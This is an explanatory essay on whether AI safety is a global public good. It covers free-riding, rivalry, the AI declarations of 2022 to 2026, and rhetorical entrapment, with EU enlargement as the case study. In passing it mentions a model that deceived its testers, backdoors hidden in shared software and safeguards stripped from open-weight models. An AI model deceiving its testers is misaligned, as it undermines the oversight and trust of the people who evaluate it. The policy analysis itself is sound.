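# AI Safety as a Global Public Good: What the Declarations of 2022 to 2026 Say and Whether They Changed State Behavior

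## Shared risk, common security and public goods

Since 2022, scientists, governments and the United Nations have issued a series of declarations that present the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as shared by all countries. Their common premise is that an accident or misuse in one country could hurt people in many others, so no government can deal with the danger alone. Some signatories go further and describe AI safety, meaning the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, as a "global public good". Most of these texts have no legal force. Finding out what governments did after signing them is fairly easy, but establishing whether signing influenced those actions is much harder.

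The vocabulary of the declarations comes largely from two older bodies of thought. Economists explained why people fail to pay for public goods, which everybody wants and nobody can be kept from using. Cold War advocates of disarmament argued for common security, the idea that a state cannot be safe while its adversary feels threatened. The two ideas appear together in speeches, but they concern different problems.

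### What makes a good public

Economists call a good public if it is non-rival and non-excludable, regardless of who supplies it. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which covers anything that serves the public or that the government provides. A good is non-rival if one person's consumption takes nothing away from anyone else's. The American economist Paul Samuelson described this property in 1954, writing of goods that "all enjoy in common". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry illustrates it with a grain of rice and a Bruckner symphony. If Bob eats the grain, Sally cannot, but her enjoyment of the symphony leaves his intact. Richard Musgrave, another economist, added non-excludability in 1959. A good is non-excludable if nobody can keep others from benefiting, as when Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house but cannot stop Sally next door from walking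 home by it.

A public good has both properties. Goods with only one, or neither, fall into three other groups. The table takes its examples from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and fourteen other researchers from institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere.

| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
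| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

A good can move from one category to another. Radio was a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, until digital technology let broadcasters shut out listeners who had not paid. Land is private largely because courts enforce an owner's right to keep people off it. An invention can also belong to two categories at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the idea of a steam engine is a public good, while any particular steam engine is a private one. Similarly, in AI, a published method for testing a model is a different kind of good from the scarce computer chips needed to run the test.

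Public goods also differ in reach, from a streetlight that serves one street to an army that serves a nation. *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, a policy text from the early 2000s, defines a global public good as one whose benefits extend to "all countries, people, and generations". The usual examples are a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war. The eradication of smallpox protects all countries, including those that did not pay for vaccination.

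### Why markets and states supply too little

Because nobody can be excluded from a public good, people can enjoy it without contributing, which economists call free-riding. In the encyclopedia's example, a radio station would be worth 100 each to Bob and Sally and would cost 150 to build. If Sally is willing to pay, Bob gains 100 by letting her cover the whole cost and 25 by splitting it with her. If she isn't, he gains nothing by keeping his money and loses 50 by building the station alone. Bob is better off not paying in either case, and so is Sally, so the station doesn't get built even though it would be worth 200 to them together.

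A private company cannot easily provide a public good, because it has no way to charge people it cannot exclude. Many economists, including Samuelson, concluded that governments should provide such goods and tax people to pay for them. But even a government has difficulty working out how much to provide, because people who expect to be taxed according to how much they say they want a good have a reason to understate it.

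The American economist Mancur Olson turned this into a general theory of groups. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group will not act on their common interest unless somebody compels them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part, contrary to what many social scientists had assumed. He added that this holds even when the members agree unanimously about the goal and how to reach it. By his theory, the agreement recorded in a declaration is therefore not enough to make a large group of states act. Olson's best evidence was the nation-state. States can draw on patriotism, ideology, a shared culture and the usefulness of law and order, yet he could find no major state in modern history that had supported itself on voluntary contributions. They all levy taxes, and no world government exists to tax states to fund a global public good.

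Small groups come closer to providing enough of a public good, but they still fall short. A member with a large enough stake may pay for some or all of the good and let the rest benefit. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to countries in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), using military alliances as the test. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, each of which benefits from whatever defense the other buys. In the simplest version of the model, Big Atlantis buys as much as it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys none. More realistic assumptions make the split less extreme but still lopsided, and the total remains below what would be best for the two together.

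The figures for NATO in 1964 fit the model loosely. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defense, Germany 5.5 percent, Belgium 3.7 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. But Portugal, which had one of the smallest economies in the alliance and was fighting colonial wars in Africa, spent 7.7 percent, so economic size was not the only factor. Olson and Zeckhauser also allowed for an exception: countries in all-out war, or that feel exceptionally insecure, may not cut their own effort as their allies' effort grows. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as the American contribution grew. If AI works the same way, the governments most frightened of it should free-ride least.

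Blomquist and colleagues apply the reasoning to AI companies as well as to states. A company pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit. A state may spend too little on safety because it expects to benefit from what others spend, and also because it fears that a rival will skimp on safety and put the savings into more powerful systems. However, they point out that a great power might have enough at stake to pay for safety on its own. Such a government would have acted with or without a declaration, so its spending would be poor evidence that the declaration worked.

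### Common security

Common security is the idea that a state is safe only when its adversary also feels safe, so the two must build their security together. The term comes from the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, which the Swedish politician Olof Palme led and whose members included Americans and Soviets. The commission adopted its report on 25 April 1982, at a low point of the Cold War. Its central principle, which the Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* (2022) reprints, was that countries should base their security on "a commitment to joint survival" and not on threatening to destroy each other. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1985) explained the reasoning: a country's safety depends on how its potential adversaries react to its actions, so in the long run no country can make itself safe through its own military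 decisions alone.

National defense shows how common security differs from the economists' public goods problem. Inside a country, defense is the textbook public good, and the difficulty is getting everyone to pay for it. Olson remarked in a footnote that the same military spending can be a "public bad" for another country. The commission was concerned with this effect on other countries. Two armed rivals may each spend too much out of fear, and common security requires restraint from both. With AI, both problems can arise at once. Two governments may each neglect safety research in the hope that the other will do it, and each may also rush to build stronger systems because it fears the other.

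### Declarations and treaties

A nonbinding declaration is a public statement of shared aims that creates no legal duty and has no penalty for breach. A treaty is a written agreement that creates duties between states under international law. If a state breaches those duties, the others can raise the breach with it directly or, if the treaty provides for a court, bring a case there. Governments commonly need domestic approval before a treaty binds them, while a declaration needs only the consent of the government's representative at the meeting, which is a large part of its appeal.

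The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, while the January 2022 joint statement by the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" is a declaration. In February 2022, as the Olof Palme International Center recounts, Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The invasion violated the United Nations Charter, a treaty. The threat was hard to reconcile with the January statement, but the statement gave nobody a legal claim against Russia.

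States also leave treaties, so the contrast should not be overstated. In 2019, the United States and Russia abandoned their agreement banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Nonbinding texts also differ depending on who endorses them. Scientists who sign a joint statement commit only themselves, while ministers who endorse a summit declaration do so on behalf of their governments. A UN General Assembly resolution on AI records the position of the world's governments, but as a recommendation.

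### Three claims that the declarations run together

Three claims about AI tend to appear together in these texts: that its risks cross borders, that AI safety is a global public good, and that AI itself should be a public good, open to every country. People easily confuse them, although they differ greatly.

Suppose a company discovers that its newest model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If the risks of AI cross borders, the company's government ought to consult other governments. It would tell them what the company found, ask whether their own developers have seen the same thing, and agree with them on whom to call in an emergency. This takes some candor but very little money. If AI safety is a global public good, governments ought to fund the tests that detect such an ability and the safeguards that block it, and give both to developers everywhere, including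 those in countries that contributed nothing. If AI itself should be open to all, the government ought to share the model, or the chips and training that would let other countries build their own.

The last of these demands can work against the other two, since handing over the model without reliable safeguards would spread the ability that prompted the warning. Paying for safety is also hard to separate from sharing technology. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which some research that makes a model safer also makes it more capable, so a government that publishes the research may help its rivals.

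None of these claims follows from the one before it. At their meeting in Venice in September 2024, the Chinese and Western scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) reasoned that AI safety has to count as a global public good because the risks of AI are global. Economists call a harm that crosses a border an externality, an effect on people who had no part in the activity that caused it. But many externalities involve no public good. A beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, for example, but that does not make their services non-rivalrous or impossible to withhold. The scientists may well be right about AI safety, but the spread of the danger does not establish that the protection is non-rivalrous and non-excludable, as a public good must be.

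The claim that AI itself should be a public good, by contrast, is a proposal. AI is excludable for now, because companies can refuse customers and governments can block exports, as the Biden administration set out to do with new restrictions in January 2025. The proposal's supporters want what *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods* calls a "de facto" public good, one that is open to everybody because somebody decided to open it.

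The signatories also apply the label "global public good" to different things. Blomquist and colleagues compared four texts from July and September 2024. The IDAIS scientists applied it to safety measures and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration applied it mainly to scientific knowledge about AI, a group of Chinese scholars applied it to the capacity to govern AI, and a UN advisory body applied it to knowledge, standards and infrastructure, among other things. A government can endorse all of this language and then hold another meeting, which is usually the least demanding action it implies.

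### The declarations by date

- April 2022: *Common Security 2022*, which Sundström (2022) and her colleagues launched in Stockholm on the 21st
- October 2023: China's Global AI Governance Initiative
- October 2023: first IDAIS statement, Ditchley Park, England
- November 2023: Bletchley Declaration, England
- March 2024: IDAIS statement, Beijing
- March 2024: UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI
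- May 2024: Seoul Declaration
- July 2024: UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building
- July 2024: Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance
- July 2024: *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a Chinese working report
- September 2024: IDAIS statement, Venice
- September 2024: Manhattan Declaration, New York
- September 2024: *Governing AI for Humanity*, from the UN's advisory body on AI
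- November 2024: US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons, one of the US–China agreements of 2024 to 2026
- February 2025: Paris summit statement
- July 2025: China's Global AI Governance Action Plan
- August 2025: UN General Assembly resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI
- February 2026: New Delhi summit declaration
- July 2026: founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, Shanghai

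## Whether AI safety is a public good

"AI safety" can mean a result or the work that produces it. The result is a low chance that an AI system causes a disaster, and it meets both of the economists' conditions for a public good, which are that one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's and that nobody can be excluded. If developers keep their models from helping a terrorist start a pandemic, people in Peru and California are equally protected, whether or not they paid for it. The work meets these conditions only partly, because it uses scarce chips and skilled researchers, and a company can keep much of what it learns to itself. The declarations' claim that AI safety is a public good is therefore true of the result but only partly true of the work.

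Ordinary customers will also pay for some safety. A bank that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model loses money when the agent makes mistakes, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which a developer invests in safety because it can charge its business customers more for access. In that model, the developer generally invests more when those customers compete with one another.

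Such payments cover only the harm that falls on customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems used to make intimate images of people without their consent. Those people suffer the harm, but the price of the product doesn't reflect it. The public-good argument concerns such harm to outsiders, and it is strongest for disasters that would cross borders.

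### A worked example

Suppose four states each consider funding one unit of safety effort, perhaps a year of research on how to stop models from helping to make biological weapons. The effort costs the state that funds it 1 and gives every state, including that one, a benefit of 0.4. The funding state loses 0.6, but the four states together receive 1.6, a net gain of 0.6.

If all four states contribute, each receives 1.6 and ends up 0.6 ahead. But a state that contributes nothing while the other three contribute still receives 1.2. Whatever the others do, each state is 0.6 better off not contributing. If they all reason this way, none contributes and they all end up with zero.

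An agreement can help a little even if nobody enforces it. Three states that agree to contribute each end up 0.2 ahead. If one quits, the other two would each lose 0.2 by carrying on, so they would stop, and the quitter would lose its gain too. That threat can hold three states together but not four, because when one of four quits, the other three still gain by carrying on, and the quitter knows it. The economist Scott Barrett described this weakness of large agreements in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Countries can punish a defector by withdrawing their own effort, but when an agreement has many members, they often hurt themselves more by withdrawing than by carrying on. He pointed out that other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States declined to join.

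A single indivisible project is easier to fund. If the four states need only one unit between them, such as a shared testing laboratory, they can split the bill, each paying 0.25 for a benefit of 0.4. Barrett thought countries would probably supply such goods as long as they coordinated their contributions. His examples included CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would probably not have been worth the cost to any one country.

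Now suppose that one of the four states has far more at stake and gets 1.2 from its own unit of effort. It has a net gain of 0.2 even if it acts alone, and the others benefit without contributing. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". But suppose the research also delays this state's AI program, so that it loses its lead over a rival, and that it values this lead at 0.5. It would now lose 0.3 by going ahead, so it stops, although the other three would have gained 1.2 between them. In principle they could compensate it for the loss and still come out ahead, but few governments would accept compensation for giving up a military lead.

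The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they keep free-riding apart from the fear of falling behind.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In the example, each unit of effort adds the same amount of protection whoever supplies it. Other public goods work differently. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for combining separate efforts. If three states make efforts of 8, 5 and 2, total protection is 15 when the efforts add up, 2 when everyone is only as safe as the least careful state makes them, and 8 when only the largest effort counts. The rule also determines how best to divide the same 15 units of effort among the three states.

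| Rule | Efforts of 8, 5 and 2 | Efforts of 5, 5 and 5 | Efforts of 15, 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Best shot | 8 | 5 | 15 |

In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett illustrated the rules with climate change, smallpox and an asteroid. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so only countries' total emissions matter. Smallpox remained a danger to everyone until health workers stopped the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977. One country could deflect an asteroid for the whole world.

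Hirshleifer found that undersupply is mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under the best-shot rule. A state that does less than all the others under the weakest-link rule lowers its own protection too, so it cannot free-ride on them. Under the best-shot rule, once one state has made an effort of 8, another state's effort of 5 adds nothing, so each state has a reason to wait for another to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed the pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

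Barrett nonetheless treated the asteroid as the easy case, because a country facing extinction would pay to deflect it whatever the others did. The two views are compatible, since a country tempted to wait for others when the stakes are moderate would be foolish to do so when they are enormous. He was less hopeful about problems that depend on the weakest link, because a state may be willing to do its part but unable to. He doubted that the world could have eradicated smallpox if it had had to start after Somalia's government fell in 1991.

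Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum had already applied this distinction to AI, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. They argued that whether a good depends on one actor or on several combined partly determines how hard it is to cooperate. AI safety includes goods of both types.

Incident reports come closest to a public good whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. If a company in Seoul reports that its model deceived its testers, developers in Paris learn from it, and each further report adds to what they know. Blomquist and colleagues put shared safety standards in this group too, because they need broad participation. But the reason they give is that developers may move to countries with looser rules, which seems closer to a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone.

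Openly released models are a clearer case of the weakest link. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. If one developer releases a dangerous model this way, the others cannot recall it, however careful they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Casper, Mindermann and Galeev wrote with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A dangerous ability that a leading company restricts may therefore appear in a downloadable model within a year. For now, few countries have a developer that can build such a model, so there are few potential weak links.

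Research breakthroughs are best-shot goods. If one laboratory found a way to prove mathematically that a model will never explain how to make a nerve agent, developers everywhere could use the method. It therefore makes sense to concentrate money and talent on such problems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed doing this through an international "Safety Project" that would offer researchers exceptional computing power and access to models. But a discovery protects people only after developers adopt it, and safety then depends again on the least careful developer. According to Casper and colleagues, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

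### What an owner can withhold

In their March 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues divided AI safety into three layers: the systems themselves, knowledge about them, and the institutions that govern them. Each layer has parts that spread freely and parts that a company or government can withhold.

| Layer | What others can freely use | What an owner can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Open-source tests and safety protocols | Techniques that also improve performance; computing power |
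| Knowledge | Published research on how models behave and fail | Unpublished findings, at least for a time; the expertise to apply them |
| Institutions | Procedures for responding to incidents; good regulatory practice | Trained staff and the capacity to carry the procedures out |

They argue that safety remains a public good even when the tools for producing it are withheld. A company can patent a technique for making models more reliable, but it cannot stop others from benefiting when fewer models fail. They are right, and this is why withholding the tools is so harmful. A government that keeps a safety method secret to protect its lead leaves foreign models more dangerous, including to its own citizens.

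They also expect safety findings to spread eventually, because AI researchers have traditionally published their papers and shared their code. That depends on companies continuing to publish and share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that companies will do too little exploratory research, because they pay for it up front and much of its value goes to others.

Tests can move from one category of good to another, as radio did. A benchmark is a standard set of problems for measuring what a model can do. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) classes a well-designed benchmark as a public good once it becomes a public standard, and predicts that private funders will supply too few. But published questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well without having the skill. A tester can avoid this by keeping the questions secret, which makes the benchmark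 excludable.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of the safety-capability paradox. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones rated highly. Developers can use it to make a model refuse harmful requests, but it also improves the model's performance.

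Blomquist and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of work. They thought developers could share tools for detecting harmful content, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and access controls without spreading new capabilities. They considered other areas closely tied to capability, including alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and scalable oversight (research on supervising systems as they become too advanced for people to check directly).

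Evaluation methods appear on both lists. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is cited in one passage as research that could enable riskier applications and in another as work that researchers might credibly separate from capabilities. This overlap is probably inherent in the subject. A tool that finds the part of a model responsible for deception may also help an engineer find the part that is slowing it down.

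Governments could fairly easily reach an international agreement to share incident plans and access controls. But if AI systems become hard to control, alignment and oversight will matter most, and those are the areas where sharing is most likely to help a competitor.

### Where rivals could cooperate

Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of technical safety two rival states could work on together without harming themselves. They considered four dangers. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help one state more than the other, reveal secrets, or give one state a chance to harm the other, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

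The two easier areas were verification and shared protocols. Verification means checking a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. An inspector can confirm the figure without learning how to build a better model, although a visit to a data center might reveal its security arrangements. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are easier because they mostly record what all sides already know.

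They expected more trouble with infrastructure and evaluations. Researchers can use shared computers to train dangerous models as well as to study them. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can, and the methods they use can also make it more useful. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Testing a model's skill at cyberattacks may also require a government to reveal sensitive information about its own defenses. Tests for false or biased answers carry less of this risk.

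The ranking is of little help in deciding which areas are worth cooperating on, because Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation and left its specific benefits to later research. Verification, for example, protects nobody until states have an agreement to verify.

Casper and colleagues are more optimistic. They say safety research is often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for sales. They cite Bucknall and colleagues for this, but count some risk evaluations among the promising areas, although the earlier paper placed evaluations among the harder ones. The aviation comparison is also generous, because governments fear that a rival will use better AI as a weapon, and Airbus has no such fear about Boeing's airliners.

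### Objections to the label

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a public good may make the few companies and governments that build the most capable models seem no more responsible for it than anybody else. But knowing who benefits from a good does not settle who ought to pay for it. Clean air is a public good, for example, and a factory that pollutes it should still fit a filter. A diplomat can nonetheless use the phrase "public good" to obscure who is responsible, especially in a text that names no developer and assigns no tasks. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, which make it clearer who has to do what and which came before international rules in aviation and nuclear safety.

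Poorer countries, which build few advanced models, object instead that they may have to follow safety rules that richer countries wrote, and that those rules could slow their access to the technology. Many of them similarly feared that emissions limits would hold back their industries, and the UN climate convention includes the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to address this concern.

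The agreement to protect the ozone layer went further. After amending it in 1990, its members compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying and threatened countries that stayed out with trade restrictions. Barrett argued that differences between countries can make a public good easier to supply, because those with the most to gain can pay the others to take part.

However, someone has to pay, and they may be reluctant even when the benefits far exceed the cost. Eradicating smallpox took about $100 million in outside aid over roughly ten years and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Yet Barrett called the voluntary contributions "miserly" and said the campaign nearly failed.

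Calling safety a public good also gives people a reason to relabel other work as safety. A company could describe a more capable model as a safer one to win public money or good publicity, a practice known as "safety-washing". No complete remedy exists yet, and Blomquist and colleagues leave it to future research to find reliable ways of telling real safety improvements from relabeled ones. A cautious funder could support only work plainly separate from capabilities, but would then neglect much of alignment.

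People can also stretch the label "public good" to cover anything they approve of. Anomaly (2009) criticized Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) on these grounds, because it counted the protection of human rights as a global public good. Anomaly argued that an outcome can be morally desirable without everybody desiring it, and that the concept is appealing because it picks out goods that people want whatever their moral views. With AI, hardly any government wants an engineered pandemic, but governments disagree about what a chatbot should say about politics or how much privacy its users deserve. The claim that AI safety is a public good is therefore more convincing when "safety" means preventing disasters than when it also covers bias and privacy, as it does for Blomquist and colleagues.

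Rivalry is a harder problem than any of these. One test that separates it from free-riding is whether a state would accept an offer to pay for its safety work. In the worked example, an ordinary state would accept, since it would gain 0.4 for nothing. If the work also made it lose a lead worth 0.5, it would refuse even a free unit, because it would end up 0.1 worse off. Paying for the work would not solve that problem unless the payment also made up for the lost lead.

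There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People playing a game are only a rough guide to how governments behave, but the result fits a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues, described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The model combines the mutual fear of a nuclear arms race with the advantage of coming first in a patent race.

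*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, found that researchers who write about such races largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation between developers and states credible and enforceable.

This changes the remedy without refuting the public-good analysis. If two rivals slow down by the same amount, and each can check that the other has done so, neither need lose ground to the other. This is why verification matters so much, even though it makes no model safer by itself. But it would not end free-riding. In the worked example, two rivals that each contributed a unit would each give up 1 and receive 0.8, so they would still need a third state to join them.

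### The national-security framing

Governments can instead treat AI safety as a matter of national security. Blomquist and colleagues expect this to attract more attention and money, but also to narrow the range of risks that officials consider and to complicate work with other countries. A government that does this counts its own gains and ignores those of other countries. That does little harm if it fears a disaster enough to pay for prevention by itself. But it may also place more value on its lead over other countries, and the value of that lead was the only thing that stopped the most motivated state in the worked example.

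*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines an extreme version of this view, held by some advocates of an AI race. They argue that a country becomes more secure by pressing ahead without safety measures, because nobody will attack the stronger side. This assumes that the danger comes only from abroad. A six-month lead over a rival does little to protect a country if its own model helps a terrorist or fails during a crisis.

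Concern for national security can also lead a state to share. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about American weapons.

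## How a nonbinding declaration could constrain a state

Signing a declaration leaves a state with most of the incentives it had before. In the earlier example of four states, one that promises a unit of safety effort and does nothing is still 0.6 better off than if it had kept its promise. The declaration can change what the state does only if breaking the promise harms it in some other way, or if signing gives others new ways to pressure it. Political scientists have described several ways this could happen. One of the best developed is rhetorical entrapment, in which a state acts against its immediate preference because refusing would contradict its public statements.

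### Rhetorical entrapment

Entrapment starts when a government endorses a principle, whether because it believes in it or only because it wants to look good at a summit where endorsing requires nothing further of it. Later, someone who wants the government to act reminds it of the principle. The government then has to comply or refuse in public, and refusing would give others less reason to believe its next promise. So it complies, or at least stops objecting, without having changed its mind.

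Roughly, a state should keep its word if *p* × *c* is greater than *g*, where *g* is what it gains by breaking its word, *p* is the probability that others notice, and *c* is the value of the credibility it loses if they do. In the four-state example *g* is 0.6, so with an even chance of exposure *c* has to be more than 1.2. If the safety work would also make the state give up a lead worth 0.5 over its rival, *g* rises to 1.1 and *c* has to be more than 2.2. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why entrapment is more likely to make a state pay for a laboratory than give up an advantage.

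### How the European Union came to expand eastward

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap* (2001), used the idea to explain why the European Union (EU) agreed to admit countries that most of its members were reluctant to accept. After communist rule collapsed in 1989, the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe asked to join what was then the European Community. Of its twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted to commit early and firmly to admitting them. Schimmelfennig called the governments in favor "drivers" and the reluctant majority "brakemen".

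The member states that resisted enlargement had a good deal to lose. The candidates' combined output was only 3 percent of the Community's, but they had 44 percent as much farmland, and farm subsidies and aid to poorer regions took up about 80 percent of the common budget. Admitting them on the existing terms would have raised that budget by between 20 percent and two-thirds. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland, the main beneficiaries, feared they would receive less. France worried that the new members would side with Germany.

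The candidates also could not force the Community to admit them. The Community accounted for 40 to 65 percent of most candidates' trade, while the candidates accounted for no more than 5 percent of its members' external trade on average. At first, the terms they got roughly reflected this imbalance. The association agreements that the Community began to sign in December 1991 freed trade in industrial goods but kept protection for farm products, textiles, coal and steel, where the candidates could compete. The agreements recorded membership as the candidates' goal but did not make it a goal of the Community.

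But the members had been praising a united Europe for decades. The Community's founding treaty let any European state apply, and at Strasbourg in December 1989 its leaders declared that they aimed to overcome the divisions of Europe. During the Cold War such language had required no action, because no country in the Soviet bloc could take up the offer. Now the candidates and the members that favored admitting them quoted it constantly. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said in 1990 that members could not call these countries European and then tell them that the club was too exclusive. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, the Community's executive, complained of governments that made tearful speeches on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday. In 1991 France signed treaties supporting the membership hopes of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, while still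 obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister said publicly that he trusted the French president's word.

According to Schimmelfennig, a government in this position has three ways to avoid complying: disputing the principle, discrediting whoever invokes it, or denying that it applies to the case. The brakemen could hardly reject the idea of a democratic Europe, on which their own membership rested, or discredit Václav Havel, the Czech president. They argued instead that admitting new members would stop the existing ones from integrating further. This was a fair objection to Britain's support for enlargement, since its government seems to have hoped for exactly that, but Germany wanted both enlargement and further integration. The candidates were also not yet ready to join, but that was no reason to refuse them a promise of membership later.

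So the brakemen gave way in stages:

- June 1992, Lisbon: leaders attached to their conclusions a Commission report that treated accession almost as a settled aim.
- June 1993, Copenhagen: they agreed that the associated countries "shall become members" once they met certain conditions.
- December 1994, Essen: they adopted a strategy for preparing the candidates.
- December 1995, Madrid: they asked the Commission to speed up its assessments of the applicants.
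- March 1998: detailed negotiations began with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia.

Each early step demanded little and made the next one harder to refuse. The opponents of enlargement never came to support it. They stopped opposing it openly and fought over the details, so, oddly, minor trade concessions took far more argument than the goal of accession. Eight of the ten associated countries joined in 2004.

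Schimmelfennig made a good case against the obvious alternative explanations. The drivers had no credible threat to make, and they had not bought the brakemen off, since negotiations opened before the members had settled who would pay. But he conceded that he had no direct evidence of what moved the reluctant governments. His theory predicts that they would stay silent, so much of his evidence is the absence of objections. A government may also stay silent because it expects to have left office long before anyone has to pay, and he accepted that this expectation made it easier for the brakemen to agree. The most direct testimony comes from the memoirs of Hubert Védrine, an adviser to the French president François Mitterrand, who recalled that Mitterrand felt morally awkward about resisting.

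The setting was also unusually favorable. A treaty gave Poland the right to apply, although no court could order the members to admit it. The governments belonged to one organization, met constantly and wanted each other's cooperation on many other issues, which is true of few other groups of states.

Ukraine tried the same approach in 2022. It applied to join the EU five days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy answered each obstacle by appealing to the Union's own values (Leiden Security and Global Affairs, *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?*). In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) found strong support for the theory overall, but warned that its limits need closer study now that populist parties contest the liberal values such appeals rely on.

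### Why the audience matters more than sincerity

In Schimmelfennig's account, a declaration can constrain even a government that did not mean what it signed. A sincere government may comply to avoid the shame of breaking its word, and an insincere one may comply to protect its reputation.

*Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (Krebs and Jackson, 2007) argues that scholars should think of political rhetoric as a form of coercion. Persuasion is hard to study because researchers need to know what officials believed before and after somebody argued with them. Coercion is easier to study because the challenger only has to leave its opponent without a reply that the audience will accept, and researchers can observe from public debate what the audience will accept.

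The outcome therefore depends on the audience, which can also reward defiance. A president whose voters resent foreign criticism may gain more at home from scorning a declaration than he loses abroad. In the formula above, *c* would then be negative, and a challenge would make compliance less likely. Governments also answer to several audiences at once. In 1991 France told the candidates it supported their membership and told its partners it was in no hurry, and it was able to keep up both messages until Hungary began quoting the first in public.

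### How a norm spreads

Entrapment works on a government that has already endorsed a principle. A declaration might also influence governments that have not signed it by helping to establish a norm, which is a shared expectation about how states should behave. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. They usually need an organization to work from. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who had witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigned through it to protect wounded soldiers and the medical staff who treated them. In the second stage, a cascade, enough governments have adopted the norm that others follow quickly, often without any pressure at home. They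 follow because they want to belong or dislike being among the last to refuse. In the third stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it, as has largely happened with women's right to vote.

Women's suffrage shows how unevenly a norm can spread. Twenty countries adopted it in the 82 years from the first American women's rights convention, in 1848, to 1930, and about 48 more did in the next twenty years. The turning point came when roughly a third of the world's states had adopted it. The campaign against land mines reached a similar point in May 1997, when about 60 governments supported a ban, and by the end of that year more than 120 had signed the mine ban treaty.

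A third of the UN's present membership is about 64 states. A General Assembly resolution on AI can quickly win that many supporters, but comparing that support with the suffrage figures would be misleading, because those figures count countries that changed their laws. A fairer count for AI would include only governments that had started to impose requirements on their developers.

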